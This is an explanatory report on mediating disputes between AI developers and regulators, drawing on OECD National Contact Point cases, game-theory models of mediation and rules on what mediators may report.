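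Anyone with an interest in the matter can complain, from any country, about a company that operates in or from the NCP's country. A complaint filed in France could therefore concern a Chinese AI developer with customers there, even though China has not adopted the Guidelines. When a company has its headquarters in one country with an NCP and the problem arises in another, the NCP in the headquarters country usually leads. It led in 10 of the 15 such cases that closed in 2025. The US NCP in Washington would therefore often lead on complaints about American developers.

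The final statement is separate from each NCP's annual report to the OECD, which covers the office's work as a whole, including its caseload and staffing, and which the OECD uses to compile statistics. The statement deals with one dispute, and anyone can read it. The OECD adds the case to a public database but does not rule on it. An NCP meets the reporting part of the four-part test only loosely, because usually no minister or court has to respond to what it publishes.

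### How often does it work?

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals filed 71 percent of them, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and trade unions, not governments. A ministry in a dispute with Larkfield has its own legal powers, so it would have little use for an NCP. An NCP is more useful to people who would otherwise have no place in the talks.

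NCPs also closed 56 cases that year, most of which must have begun in earlier years. They had accepted 30 of these and turned down 26. Several counts in the table are calculated from the OECD's percentages.

| Outcome of cases closed in 2025 | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after initial assessment | 30 | 54% of 56 closed |
| Went to mediation | 12 | 40% of 30 accepted |
| Reached agreement after mediation | 3 | 25% of 12 mediated |
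| Reached agreement by any route | 7 | 23% of 30 accepted |
| Ended without agreement | 23 | 77% of 30 accepted |
| Ended without agreement mainly because the company declined mediation | 9 | 39% of 23 without agreement |
| Ended without agreement and with a determination | 7 | 30% of 23 without agreement |

The OECD's headline figure is seven agreements, but only three seem to have followed mediation. The other four presumably came from less formal help or from direct talks between the parties. This would fit the OECD's other percentages, which imply that 23 of the 30 accepted cases ended without an agreement.

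Complaints from individuals were the least likely to pass the initial assessment. Of the complaints they closed, NCPs had accepted 39 percent of the 28 from individuals and 86 percent of the 14 from campaign groups. The OECD suggests that individuals may find it hard to build a case and may not understand what an NCP can do. A lone engineer with a grievance against Larkfield would probably have a better chance if an organisation filed the complaint.

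Follow-up is the weakest step. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 had a plan for follow-up, but NCPs reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all of the NCP's recommendations in two of these cases and none in another two. In the remaining two, the NCP passed on the parties' views without reaching a conclusion.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, keeps a separate count. Its *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) covers only complaints led by communities and NGOs, so its totals should be well below the OECD's. Half of the OECD's 56 cases came from individuals, and another eight came from trade unions. The OECD treats recommendations and determinations as useful results even when the parties do not agree, whereas OECD Watch asks whether victims got a remedy. OECD Watch credits many complaints with contributing to a remedy, but it argues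 that voluntary standards are not enough and wants binding regulation.

### Uber and the missing mandate

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of drivers' organisations, complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber. It alleged that Uber had failed to properly investigate the risks its business created for drivers in several countries, including India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. The risks concerned pay, health and safety, and "deactivation" (blocking a driver's account). The federation wanted a framework agreement committing Uber to address these risks and involve drivers' representatives in doing so.

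The Dutch office took the lead because a Dutch Uber company held the contracts with drivers in some of these countries. According to the OECD's entry on the case, both sides accepted the offer of good offices but could not agree on the terms of reference, which are the mediator's mandate, so mediation never began. In the Larkfield dispute, the minister writes the mandate and the parties negotiate within it. In the Uber case, the parties had to negotiate the mandate first, which added a stage at which the process could fail.

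The federation's president gave a different account in IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), saying that Uber did not agree to take part in mediation and instead signed secret contracts with other unions. Both accounts could be true, since a company can accept an offer of help and then reject every set of terms. According to van der Neut's *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (2025), the case closed without an agreement because the two sides did not trust each other.

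The Dutch NCP then examined the complaint itself and published its final statement in May 2025. It found that Uber had fallen short in three ways:

- Uber had not dealt adequately with the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage.
- Its deactivation practices were not transparent enough and did not give drivers an effective way to complain. The NCP paid particular attention to decisions made with algorithms and to alleged racial bias.
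- Its contact with drivers and their representatives did not amount to real two-way communication.

The second finding is the part of the case closest to AI, though it concerns how a company uses automated decisions, not whether a model is safe to release. The NCP reached it without deciding whether drivers are employees, the most contentious legal question. eri.kz's *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases* explains that the office considered that question outside its mandate and held that Uber had to look into the risks to drivers either way. A mediator in an AI dispute could also set the legal question aside. Larkfield and the ministry might disagree about whether the law covers a certain model and still agree on how to test it.

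The NCP could not award the drivers any money. But van der Neut points out that a critical statement can damage a company's reputation, influence audits of its social and environmental record, and support a claim in court. Campaigners can also use such a statement to press for commitments elsewhere. Within a week of the NCP's statement, the drivers' federation announced that it would take the recommendations to the International Labour Organization, where governments were about to discuss a treaty on platform work.

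### Shein's single meeting

Shein, the online fashion retailer, went further into the process than Uber did. Two members of the French parliament complained to the French NCP about the company in June 2023. They alleged that its very cheap, fast-changing clothes depended on poor working conditions and harmed the environment, and that it disclosed too little about how it made them.

The French NCP's final statement, *SHEIN in France* (2025), gives an unusually detailed timeline. The NCP accepted the complaint in September 2023 and heard each side separately the following month, but did not propose mediation until September 2024. The parties met for mediation only once, on February 17, 2025, at the economy ministry in Paris, and disagreed about nearly everything in the complaint. Ten days later the NCP decided to move on to its conclusions.

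The parties also came to that meeting with very different information. Shein had given the NCP documents about its supplier audits on condition that the complainants did not see them, even though the complainants had signed a confidentiality agreement a year earlier. The French NCP wrote that it regretted this. Without seeing the evidence, the MPs could hardly judge whether Shein was dealing with the problems in its factories. A neutral expert might have helped by reading the audits and telling both sides, in general terms, what they showed.

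Even with better information, the two sides might not have reached a deal. The MPs objected to the whole business model, which they called "completely outdated", and Shein was not going to give it up. Shein might have accepted narrower terms, such as publishing more about its suppliers.

In September 2025 the NCP found that Shein had not observed several parts of the Guidelines. It acknowledged that the company had published more about its supply chain while the case was open, and it took some credit for this. The claim is plausible, but the NCP was judging its own influence. Shein also faced new European disclosure laws and had other reasons to publish.

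Shein disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *Shein* (2025), it said the process had at times not been the neutral mediation it was supposed to be, because the NCP had consulted only "known critics of Shein". This objection has some substance, since the outside bodies the NCP heard in February 2024 represented the French fashion industry, whose members presumably compete with Shein. But the NCP questioned Shein directly, let it comment on the draft, and amended the text afterwards. Shein also complained that the NCP had faulted it under laws that did not yet apply. The NCP had acknowledged that some of these laws were not yet in force for companies, but thought Shein could prepare for them.

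### Does the prospect of a determination bring companies to the table?

In theory, a company that expects the NCP to publish its own verdict has a reason to settle first, but also a reason to stay away, since whatever it says in mediation might influence the verdict. The statistics give some support to the idea that the prospect of a verdict encourages companies to take part in mediation, but not that it leads them to settle.

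| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company refusal as the main reason for failure (share of cases without agreement) | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| Agreement rate (share of mediated cases) | 73% | 57% | 25% |

Companies refused less often over these three years, and the share of cases without agreement that led to a determination rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. But the OECD's percentages imply that mediated agreements fell from five or six in 2024 to three in 2025. Some companies that would once have refused may now attend to avoid being accused of refusing, without intending to concede much.

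These figures cannot show what caused the change. The numbers are very small, and NCPs usually make determinations after talks have failed, so a year with more failed talks will tend to have more determinations. Only seven NCPs made any determinations in cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, so a company facing one of the other offices had much less reason to fear one.

Results vary from case to case. The oil company Pluspetrol refused to talk to Indigenous groups from the Peruvian Amazon despite the prospect of an examination, and the Dutch NCP went on to examine their complaint and publish detailed criticism. The carmaker Stellantis accepted mediation over its disclosures about cobalt suppliers. The talks failed, but the Dutch NCP found that Stellantis had met the disclosure rules that applied at the time, according to eri.kz. A company with a decent case may therefore see little reason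 to settle.

Shein's experience may discourage other companies from cooperating, because it took part for more than two years and still received a critical determination, as it might have if it had refused. Cooperation would be more attractive if NCPs treated cooperative companies noticeably better, for example by giving them time to make changes before publishing a determination.

In the best example of a complaint that led to a settlement, the NCP issued no determination and held no formal mediation. In August 2024 an international union federation complained to the Dutch NCP that the sweet maker Perfetti Van Melle was obstructing a union in Türkiye. The company and the local union began their own talks. Both sides thought that publishing the NCP's initial assessment, which was already written, might disturb the negotiations, so the NCP kept it private and paused the case. The parties then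 reached an agreement. The complaint probably put pressure on the company, and the NCP then helped most by staying quiet. Other mediators also have to decide how much to disclose and when.

A determination may also help the parties settle years after talks have failed. In January 2022 the British NCP found that Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar producers, had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The NCP contacted the parties again in September 2024 as part of its follow-up. They resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and eventually reached an agreement. It is unclear whether the determination, the follow-up or something else led them to resume talks.

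The prospect of a determination seems to get some companies to enter mediation, but there is little sign that it makes them agree.

### What the AI guidance adds

In 2026 the OECD adopted its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean the work a company does to find, prevent and deal with the harm its business may cause. The Guidelines already expected this of AI companies, but they are quite general because they apply to every industry. Guidance for a single industry makes it easier to decide what a complaint should be about. The OECD has similar guidance for clothing and footwear, and the French NCP hired an expert in that field for the Shein case.

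The new guidance should help an NCP ask Larkfield more precise questions, such as how it looked for dangerous capabilities and what it did about those it found, but it gives the NCP no power to enforce the answers. It would probably also help little in a dispute over whether to test a model for 40 days or 50, because due diligence is mainly about having a sound process. The OECD expects only that the role of NCPs in AI cases "may continue to evolve".

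No complaint against a developer of advanced AI models appears to have become public. One could still be under way, because NCPs keep much of their work confidential. In 2025 they received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies. This was nearly double the sector's usual share. The closest known cases concern other kinds of technology companies, such as Uber and the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor.

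Telenor's case shows the risk of agreements that leave the hard part for later. Campaigners complained in 2021 about the sale of its Myanmar business, which they feared would put customers at risk. Mediation produced a memorandum that provided for an independent study of the country's digital sector and for exploring a relief fund or similar scheme for people in digital danger. The parties then disagreed about the relief scheme and cancelled a follow-up session. The Norwegian NCP published critical findings in December 2025. Two AI developers who agreed to "explore" a joint testing programme could easily end up in the same position.

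Annex B of the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) concerns the use of AI to write complaints, not complaints about AI. The office did not accept the case, an employment dispute brought by a man in the Philippines. Some of his submissions cited parts of the Guidelines that do not exist. For example, he relied on paragraphs 1 to 5 of the tax chapter, which has only two paragraphs. The independent examiner, John Southalan, suspected that the man had used a chatbot without checking its output. The man said that he had used drafting tools to organise his material and overcome language barriers. Southalan made no finding on the point, and the annex contains his own views, which the office has not necessarily endorsed.

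His advice would apply to most mediators. He welcomes AI tools that help people who lack money or fluent English, but wants the facts in a submission to come from the person who files it. He also warns against uploading confidential papers to a chatbot, since this may amount to giving them to a third party. He argues that a polished argument proves little, because a chatbot would write a persuasive case within seconds that a company acted consistently with the Guidelines, or inconsistently if that one word in the request were changed. A mediator between AI developers, who have better tools than anyone, should expect many such documents.

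### Too slow for a release date

The cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 took an average of 883 days, or about 29 months. This was six months faster than the year before, but still twice the 12 to 14 months that cases are supposed to take. Two cases took more than five and a half years. The ministry in the Larkfield dispute wants 120 days of extra testing, and an average NCP case would last about seven times as long as that.

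The Uber complaint took just over four years. The drivers filed it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Dutch NCP published its findings, ChatGPT was two and a half years old and OpenAI had replaced the model behind it several times. A finding about how Larkfield tested a model could easily arrive after the company had withdrawn that model from sale.

Understaffing causes some of the delay. A peer review, summarised in the OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026), praised the Dutch office but found that a heavy caseload and complicated international cases had often delayed its work. Translation, fact-finding and coordination between countries also take time.

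Mediation itself takes up little of the time spent on a complaint. In the Shein case, the French National Contact Point needed less than three months to accept the complaint and about seven to write its conclusions after the only meeting. Most of the remaining time went on hearings, waiting, and arranging for the two sides to meet. An office that dealt only with AI could save much of this time by keeping a list of mediators and technical experts ready and by setting a date for the first meeting when it accepts a complaint. It would still struggle to investigate a disputed model in 60 days if the developer refused to cooperate.

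Current NCPs are suited to complaints about company practices that continue from one model to the next. For example, a campaign group might complain that Larkfield ignores outside researchers who report dangerous behaviour in its models. If the company is still ignoring them 29 months later, the NCP's recommendations will be as relevant as when the group complained.

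## How can someone with no power to decide change the outcome?

Like a National Contact Point, the retired engineer in the Larkfield dispute could not order anyone to do anything, but she could change the outcome by controlling what each side learned about the other. Economists and political scientists have modeled this mathematically. None of the models below deals with AI, so any lesson for AI safety is extrapolated from other disputes.

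### Why talks fail when a deal exists

Suppose the ministry would settle for as few as 40 extra days of testing. Larkfield's limit is either 42 days or 50, depending on how much it fears a court case, and the ministry thinks the two are equally likely. A deal is possible either way. If the ministry makes a final demand of 42 days, Larkfield will accept, and the ministry gets 2 days more than its minimum. If it demands 50, it has an even chance of getting 10 days more, which is worth 5 on average. The ministry therefore demands 50 and accepts an even chance of ending up in court.

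Larkfield could try to prevent this by revealing its limit. But a company that would accept 50 days also has an incentive to claim that it can't go above 42, so the ministry has no reason to believe the claim.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) describes the same problem between two countries close to war. One country makes a final offer without knowing how much fighting would hurt the other, and its best offer carries a 50 percent chance of war. Talking first doesn't help, because a country that dreads war will pretend that it doesn't.

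### How hiding weakness can prevent a conflict

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked what a mediator could do about private information if she had no money to offer, no threats to make and no information of her own. In their model, two parties want to divide a prize. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Conflict destroys part of the prize, and a strong party does better in conflict than a weak one. In a legal dispute, a strong party might be one with evidence that would persuade a judge.

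Each party privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak, and it can lie. She then proposes a division or ends the talks. If either party rejects her proposal, conflict follows.

Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and conflict would reduce its value to 70. A strong party beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and evenly matched parties each win half the time. A strong party then expects 56 from a conflict with a weak party and 35 from a conflict with another strong one. If it thinks the other side is equally likely to be strong or weak, it expects 45.5 from conflict, so it prefers an equal split, which gives it 50. If it learns that the other side is weak, it expects 56 from conflict and rejects the equal split.

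This shows one step of the argument, not the full equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that neither party would want to change on its own. With even odds of facing a strong opponent, the parties would accept an equal split without a mediator, as long as neither revealed its strength. The difficult cases start when those odds fall below two in seven, or about 29 percent, because a strong party then expects more than 50 from conflict and rejects the equal split.

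If the chance is one in four, the formulas in the paper lead to the following method:

| What the parties tell the mediator | What she does |
|---|---|
| Both say they are strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in four, and otherwise ends the talks |
| One says strong, the other weak | Proposes 50–50 five times in eight, and otherwise 56–44 in favour of the strong party |
| Both say they are weak | Proposes 50–50 about four times in five, and otherwise 56–44 in favour of either party at random |

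A strong party that receives a 50–50 proposal cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. But the mediator proposes 50–50 more often to two strong parties than to an unequal pair, so the proposal raises the chance that the opponent is strong from 25 to about 29 percent. At those odds, conflict is worth exactly 50 to the strong party, so it gains nothing by refusing.

A weak party also needs a reason to admit that it is weak. If it claims to be strong, it will sometimes get 56. But if the other party also claims to be strong, the mediator may end the talks, and a weak party expects only 14 from a conflict with a strong one. With this method, a weak party expects about 49.4 whether it lies or tells the truth. If the mediator never ended the talks, a weak party would do better by lying, and her information would be worthless.

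In this example, the risk of conflict is 25 percent if the parties say nothing about their strength, 5.4 percent if they tell each other directly, and 1.6 percent with the mediator. Direct talks do worse than mediation because a party that admits weakness to its opponent can no longer get an equal split. This makes lying more tempting, so preventing it takes a harsher penalty. To impose that penalty, talks between two strong parties would have to fail six times in seven. All these figures assume that everyone plays the best available strategy, which real negotiators may not do.

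### As good as an arbitrator

Hörner and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a mediator without enforcement power prevents conflict just as well as an arbitrator who can impose a division.

In the example, the best arbitrator would give a strong party 52.25 whenever it faced a weak one. The mediator can't propose this, because the strong party would realise its opponent was weak and fight for 56. But she can propose 50 in five cases out of eight and 56 in the other three, which also averages 52.25. The strong party accepts either proposal, so the power to impose one adds nothing.

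The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each party knows its own strength but not the other's. Both agree on the odds of facing a strong opponent and on how much conflict would destroy.
- The parties can divide the prize in any proportion, and each cares only about the size of its expected share.
- The mediator is impartial, knows only what the parties tell her, and wants to make conflict as unlikely as possible.
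- She can question each party alone and keep its answers secret.
- She can commit herself to ending the talks in some cases, even when another proposal might succeed.
- The parties understand her method, and they tell the truth and accept her proposals whenever they could not do better by acting otherwise.

Committing to end the talks is probably the hardest condition to meet. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who cannot make this commitment may do no better than direct talks. If the engineer always comes back with one more proposal, Larkfield loses nothing by pretending to be strong.

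A minister who refuses to extend the mediator's 60 days would help, but only partly. A deadline ends all unfinished talks alike, whereas the mediator in the model sometimes quits because both parties have claimed to be strong. A professional with a reputation to protect might be able to quit for that reason, but an engineer who is mediating for the first time and wants to succeed might not.

### When a go-between adds nothing

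Fey and Ramsay reach a much less encouraging conclusion about a different kind of secret, a party's costs of conflict or determination to fight. If the mediator has to learn these things from the parties themselves, she cannot achieve anything that they could not achieve by talking directly, whatever her biases and however often she travels between them.

The first Larkfield example shows why. The company's secret is how much it fears going to court. If the engineer will tell the ministry, Larkfield has the same reason to lie to her as to the ministry. If she will keep the secret, Larkfield can safely be honest with her, but the ministry learns nothing and still demands 50 days.

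The two results are compatible because only one of the secrets affects what the ministry can expect in court. When Larkfield hides the strength of its legal case, the ministry doesn't know how well it would do before a judge, and this uncertainty can make a compromise attractive. The ministry doesn't face that uncertainty when Larkfield hides how badly it needs the revenue from a launch, so it has no reason to ask for less.

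The engineer should therefore find out early what kind of secret is blocking a deal. If it is a legal opinion or a worrying test result, private meetings could make a real difference. If Larkfield is short of money and won't admit it, she will add little by carrying messages.

She can add more if she has her own source of information. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, an American envoy who visited India and Pakistan during a crisis in 1990. He showed both governments US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would gain from a war. The engineer could do something similar by having specialists rerun the disputed tests.

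The record of international disputes broadly supports this view. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only helped the parties communicate had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite estimates by the political scientist Burcu Savun, who put the chance of success at about 40 percent for well-informed mediators and 1 percent for those with no independent information. That gap probably overstates the value of information, because Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, and a state with these ties can also offer rewards or make threats.

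### When one side knows the facts and the other decides

In many disputes between a regulator and a developer, the developer knows more about the model, but the regulator makes the decision. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues studied a dispute with this structure in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009).

Suppose Larkfield's model needs between 0 and 120 days of testing, with every number equally likely. Larkfield knows the right number, but the ministry doesn't. The ministry wants the right number, while Larkfield always wants 30 days fewer.

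The ministry could ask Larkfield whether the model needs more than 100 days. If it believed the answer, it would order 110 days after a yes and 50 after a no. But if the model needs 101 days, Larkfield wants only 71. That is closer to 50 than to 110, so the company says no.

The engineer can ask the same question in private and get an honest answer. After a yes, she recommends 90 days. After a no, she usually recommends 50, but one time in ten, at random, she recommends 90 anyway. When the ministry receives a recommendation of 90, it cannot be sure that Larkfield said yes. Its best estimate of the right number is exactly 90 days, so it follows the recommendation. Larkfield is now willing to answer honestly when the model needs more than 100 days, because a yes leads to 90 days instead of 110.

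Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can do better than a method of this kind, which deliberately adds noise to the information. But the improvement is modest. Without any information, the ministry would order 60 days and typically miss the right number by about 35 days (root-mean-square error). The best mediator reduces this error to 30 days.

Arbitration does better here, with a typical error of about 24 days. The best binding rule lets Larkfield choose any number of days from 30 up. The ministry has to honour that choice, even when it shows that the model needs more testing. A safety regulator might find this hard to defend, and might not have the legal power to promise it.

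The value of mediation also depends on how far apart the two sides are. A mediator would be useful only if Larkfield wanted between 15 and 60 days fewer than the ministry. If the gap were 15 days or less, two rounds of direct talks would do as well as the best mediator. If it were 60 days or more, neither direct talks nor mediation would help, and the ministry might as well order 60 days without asking.

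### What happened in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the strong-and-weak model on 144 people, most of them students in New York. Pairs of players divided 100 points. Conflict reduced the total to 70, and a strong player facing a weak one took all of it. The players sent messages about their strength directly to each other, to a computer that followed the best method in theory, or to another participant who acted as mediator.

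When half the players were strong, the results were:

| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Pairs that avoided conflict | 57% | 55% | 50% |

The computer mediator made weak players more honest, as the theory predicts. But it didn't make peace more common, although in theory 87.5 percent of its pairs should have avoided conflict. The human mediators did worst, but they were untrained and the players didn't know what method the mediators were using, so this is weak evidence against human mediation.

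The computer's method failed partly because strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits it proposed. They had good reason to be suspicious. Under this method, a strong player has nothing to gain or lose by accepting, so conflict becomes the better choice if that player expects even a few others to lie. Only five of the 72 players in these sessions always did what the best outcome requires.

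Negotiators for a government or an AI company would still face this problem, even with more experience and time than students in a 90-minute experiment. Any expectation of lying is enough to disrupt the method, and experienced negotiators surely expect some.

A mediator could choose a sturdier method that doesn't hide either party's strength. Casella and colleagues calculate that this would bring peace in 80 percent of cases in theory, not much worse than 87.5 percent. It might not have helped in the laboratory, because when only a third of the players were strong, the computer's best method hid nothing and still did slightly worse than direct messages.

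### Do AI safety disputes fit the models?

AI developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. If Larkfield is unsure whether its model can break into networks, the engineer has no secret to protect on that point and has to help both sides find out.

*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a related situation where a mediator goes back and forth between parties and helps each one gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. The paper shows that this can always lead to an efficient settlement, while mediation without repeated visits cannot. Larkfield can hardly judge what 40 days of testing would cost or save it until it knows what the tests are likely to find, so several rounds of testing and talks would make sense. But new facts can also make a deal harder to reach. If the first tests reveal a serious weakness, the ministry may raise its minimum from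 40 days to 120, though the longer testing would probably be good for safety.

The assumption that the parties agree on the odds is also doubtful, because AI law is so new. Even the courts disagreed about Anthropic's designations, so both the company and the Pentagon could honestly have expected to win. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, conflict would leave only 70, and each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning that 70. Each then wants at least 56, which adds up to 112, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Private messages would not solve this problem, because neither party is lying, but a neutral opinion on the law or the test results might.

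The models also need something that the parties can divide, such as days of testing, so they fit the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic badly.

Disagreements about values are even harder to mediate. Suppose both sides accept that Larkfield's model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a serious attack, but the minister considers that far too high and the company considers it acceptable. The mediator has no hidden fact about the risk to reveal. If each side is unsure how strongly the other holds its view, Fey and Ramsay would expect a mediator to achieve no more than direct talks would.

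But the models of war and arbitration described above fix the possible terms in advance, so they don't measure what may be the most useful thing a good mediator can do, which is to add new terms. For example, if Larkfield released early to a few vetted customers, it would start earning money while testing continued, the public would face less risk, and neither side would have to change its mind about the one in 1,000.

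The models also leave out everyone who isn't part of the negotiation. Hörner and colleagues count any settlement as a success as long as it avoids conflict. By that standard, a deal to release a dangerous AI model after ten days of testing is as good as a deal to fix it first. A court case might serve the public better than the first deal, which is a good reason for the engineer's mandate to rule out some deals.

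Finally, the engineer can protect Larkfield's secrets only if the ministry doesn't learn them from her report. If Larkfield expects the minister to read everything it tells her, it might as well talk to him directly. In the example with the prize of 100, the risk of conflict would then rise from 1.6 back to 5.4 percent.

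## Does a duty to report help or hinder agreement?

The effect depends mostly on what the report contains and whether its reader can rule on the dispute. If the engineer told the minister only that her talks with Larkfield had failed, neither side would have much reason to hide things from her. If she also had to tell him what each side had offered, both would be more careful. The closest direct evidence comes from separated parents in California, and it is much stronger on how they felt about mediation than on whether mediation led to agreement.

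### From one word to a verdict

A mediator's report can give only the outcome, or it can go as far as judging who was to blame if the talks failed. Each thing added to the report changes what a party gains or loses by being frank with the mediator.

| Content | What the engineer might write | Why a party might be frank | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The parties met four times and did not agree | Nothing it told her will reach the minister | Almost no reason |
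| Agreed text | Larkfield will test for 45 more days | It can refuse to sign terms that it doesn't want others to read | Rivals or campaigners may see a concession |
| Positions | Larkfield would go no higher than 50 days | A moderate offer looks good | The offer may become the starting point for a judge or minister |
| Findings of fact | The model broke into two of ten test networks | Good results support its case | Bad results support the other side |
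| Recommendations | The minister should order 50 days | She may recommend what it wants | An admission may cost it the recommendation |
| Blame | Larkfield rejected every reasonable proposal | Cooperation protects it from criticism | Its real reasons for refusing may sound selfish |

Reporting positions probably harms bargaining the most. Suppose the engineer must report each side's final limit. Larkfield would accept 50 days, but it worries that a judge will take this as proof it can withstand the delay, so it tells her it can't go beyond 35. The ministry would settle for 40 but tells her it needs at least 55. She sees a gap of 20 days, even though both sides would accept anything from 40 to 50.

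Findings of fact are different because specialists can check them. A developer with good results will want the engineer to report them, so the minister will suspect a developer that discloses nothing. That suspicion could lead developers to disclose more than a promise of secrecy would, but only if the minister knows the tests exist. A developer might also stop running tests whose results it could have to disclose, which would be worse for safety than a failed mediation.

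Recommendations can help or hinder agreement because they change what happens if the parties fail to agree. If both sides can predict the number the engineer will recommend, and expect the minister to follow it, they may settle near it to save time. But if Larkfield expects her to recommend only 30 days, it has little reason to accept 45. Both sides may also spend their meetings arguing their cases to her instead of looking for terms.

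The prospect of blame makes it harder for a party to walk out, but the party can avoid blame by attending every meeting and conceding nothing important. The determinations of National Contact Points may have had this effect on some companies.

### The strongest rule against reporting

The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that American states can adopt, bans most of these reports. Under section 7, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Prohibited mediator reports*, a mediator may not send any "report, assessment, evaluation, recommendation, finding, or other communication" about the mediation to a court, agency or other authority that may rule on the dispute. She may disclose whether the mediation took place or has ended, whether the parties settled, and who attended. She may also pass on statements that fall under the Act's other exceptions, and report the abuse, neglect, abandonment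 or exploitation of a person to a protective agency.

The drafters' notes accompanying the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act* give two reasons for the ban, both drawn from professional reports of the early 1990s: fuller reports let mediators coerce the parties, and they destroy confidence in the mediator's neutrality. Ron Kelly's *Crafting ADR Law and Policy*, which credits Kelly with initiating the section, also puts coercion first. For example, the engineer could tell Larkfield that unless it accepted 48 days, her report would call it unreasonable. Larkfield might give in even if it had a strong legal case. If a mediator breaks the rule, the court may not consider what she sent.

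According to the drafters' notes, the ban covers only reports to those who may rule on the dispute, and the parties can still tell the judge about the talks as far as the Act's other rules allow. Some states have changed the wording. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Prohibited mediator reports* lets the parties agree in writing to a fuller report. New Jersey's version, reproduced in Justia's *Prohibited mediator reports* (2023), leaves out the separate permission to report abuse.

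If this law applied to the Larkfield dispute, the minister would probably count as an authority that may rule on it, since he can try to block the release. The engineer could then tell him little more than that the talks had failed. Under the Hawaiian wording, Larkfield and the ministry could agree at the start that the engineer would also send the minister her findings on the model. Larkfield could refuse, and probably would if it expected bad results.

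### The case for telling others more

The UN's *Guidance for Effective Mediation* says that confidentiality helps to win the parties' consent. But it expects mediators to work within the mandate of whoever appointed them, and a UN mandate often includes reporting to a body with power over the conflict. A strict version of section 7 would have prevented Count Bernadotte from sending the Security Council anything useful about Palestine. The guidance also asks mediators to be open, which eases this tension a little because a party that knows about the reporting duty from the start can decide what to say.

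Secrecy is easiest to defend when a settlement affects only the people who sign it, but a settlement over AI safety can affect many others. Suppose Larkfield and the ministry settle on 20 days of testing because the minister wants the story out of the newspapers before an election. The patients of a hospital that the model could knock offline take no part in the talks. If the engineer reported only that the parties had agreed, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the deal had made them safer.

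To judge such a deal, the public mainly needs the agreed text and the evidence about the model. It learns little about the risk from hearing that Larkfield once offered 38 days, or which side got angry in the third meeting. Accountability is therefore a good reason to publish the text and the findings, but a weak reason to publish negotiating positions. The parties could still put awkward terms in an unpublished side letter, so the mandate should make any unpublished term invalid.

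The aims of informing the public and reaching agreement conflict mainly over findings, because findings matter most to the public and are what a developer with bad results most wants to hide.

### What parents in California said

Since 1981, California has required parents who can't agree on custody to try mediation before a court hearing. Counties differ in what the mediator may tell the judge afterwards. In a confidential programme, the mediator may report that the parents reached an agreement but needs their written consent to describe what remains in dispute, according to the statute in WomensLaw's *Confidential mediation program* (2025). In other counties, if talks fail, the mediator recommends a custody arrangement to the court. Judges often approve these recommendations, according to Root & Rebound's *Procedures for Family Court Mediation*, so parents have good reason to care what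 the mediator thinks of them.

Both systems remain common. In a survey of 50 of the state's 58 counties, California Courts' *Family Court Services Mediation / Child Custody Recommending Counseling Models* (2019) found that 38 percent offered only the recommending model and 28 percent offered only confidential mediation. The rest offered some combination of services.

Two large surveys compared how parents experienced the two systems. *Client Evaluations of Mediation Services* (Depner, Cannata and Ricci, 1994) covers 1,388 families who went through mediation in June 1991, and 1,948 parents filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Counties that allowed recommendations handled 56 percent of the families. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Client Feedback in California Court-Based Child Custody Mediation* covers 3,328 parents surveyed in 1999.

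| Share of parents who answered favourably | Recommending courts | Confidential courts |
|---|---|---|
| Did not feel too intimidated to say what they felt (1991) | 82% | 88% |
| Did not feel pressured to accept things they did not want (1991) | 84% | 89% |
| Felt that the mediator listened (1991) | 90% | 95% |
| Did not feel rushed (1991) | 81% | 88% |
| Did not feel rushed or pressured (1999, two questions) | 81–82% | 88–90% |

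The differences are small but go in the same direction in both surveys. An analysis of the 1999 data took 18 characteristics into account, including income, legal representation and violence between the parents. Whether the court was confidential or recommending predicted parents' feedback better than any other characteristic. For two otherwise identical mothers, the estimated chance of not feeling pressured was 91 percent in a confidential court and 81 percent in a recommending one. But all 18 characteristics together explained at most 7.2 percent of the variation in parents' answers, so most of what makes a parent feel pressured must come from other factors.

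The question about intimidation is the closest these surveys come to measuring frankness. The answers suggest that the prospect of a recommendation keeps some people from speaking, though most parents in recommending courts still felt able to speak. An AI company with a legal department would probably not feel intimidated in the same way, but it might hold back just as much on its lawyers' advice.

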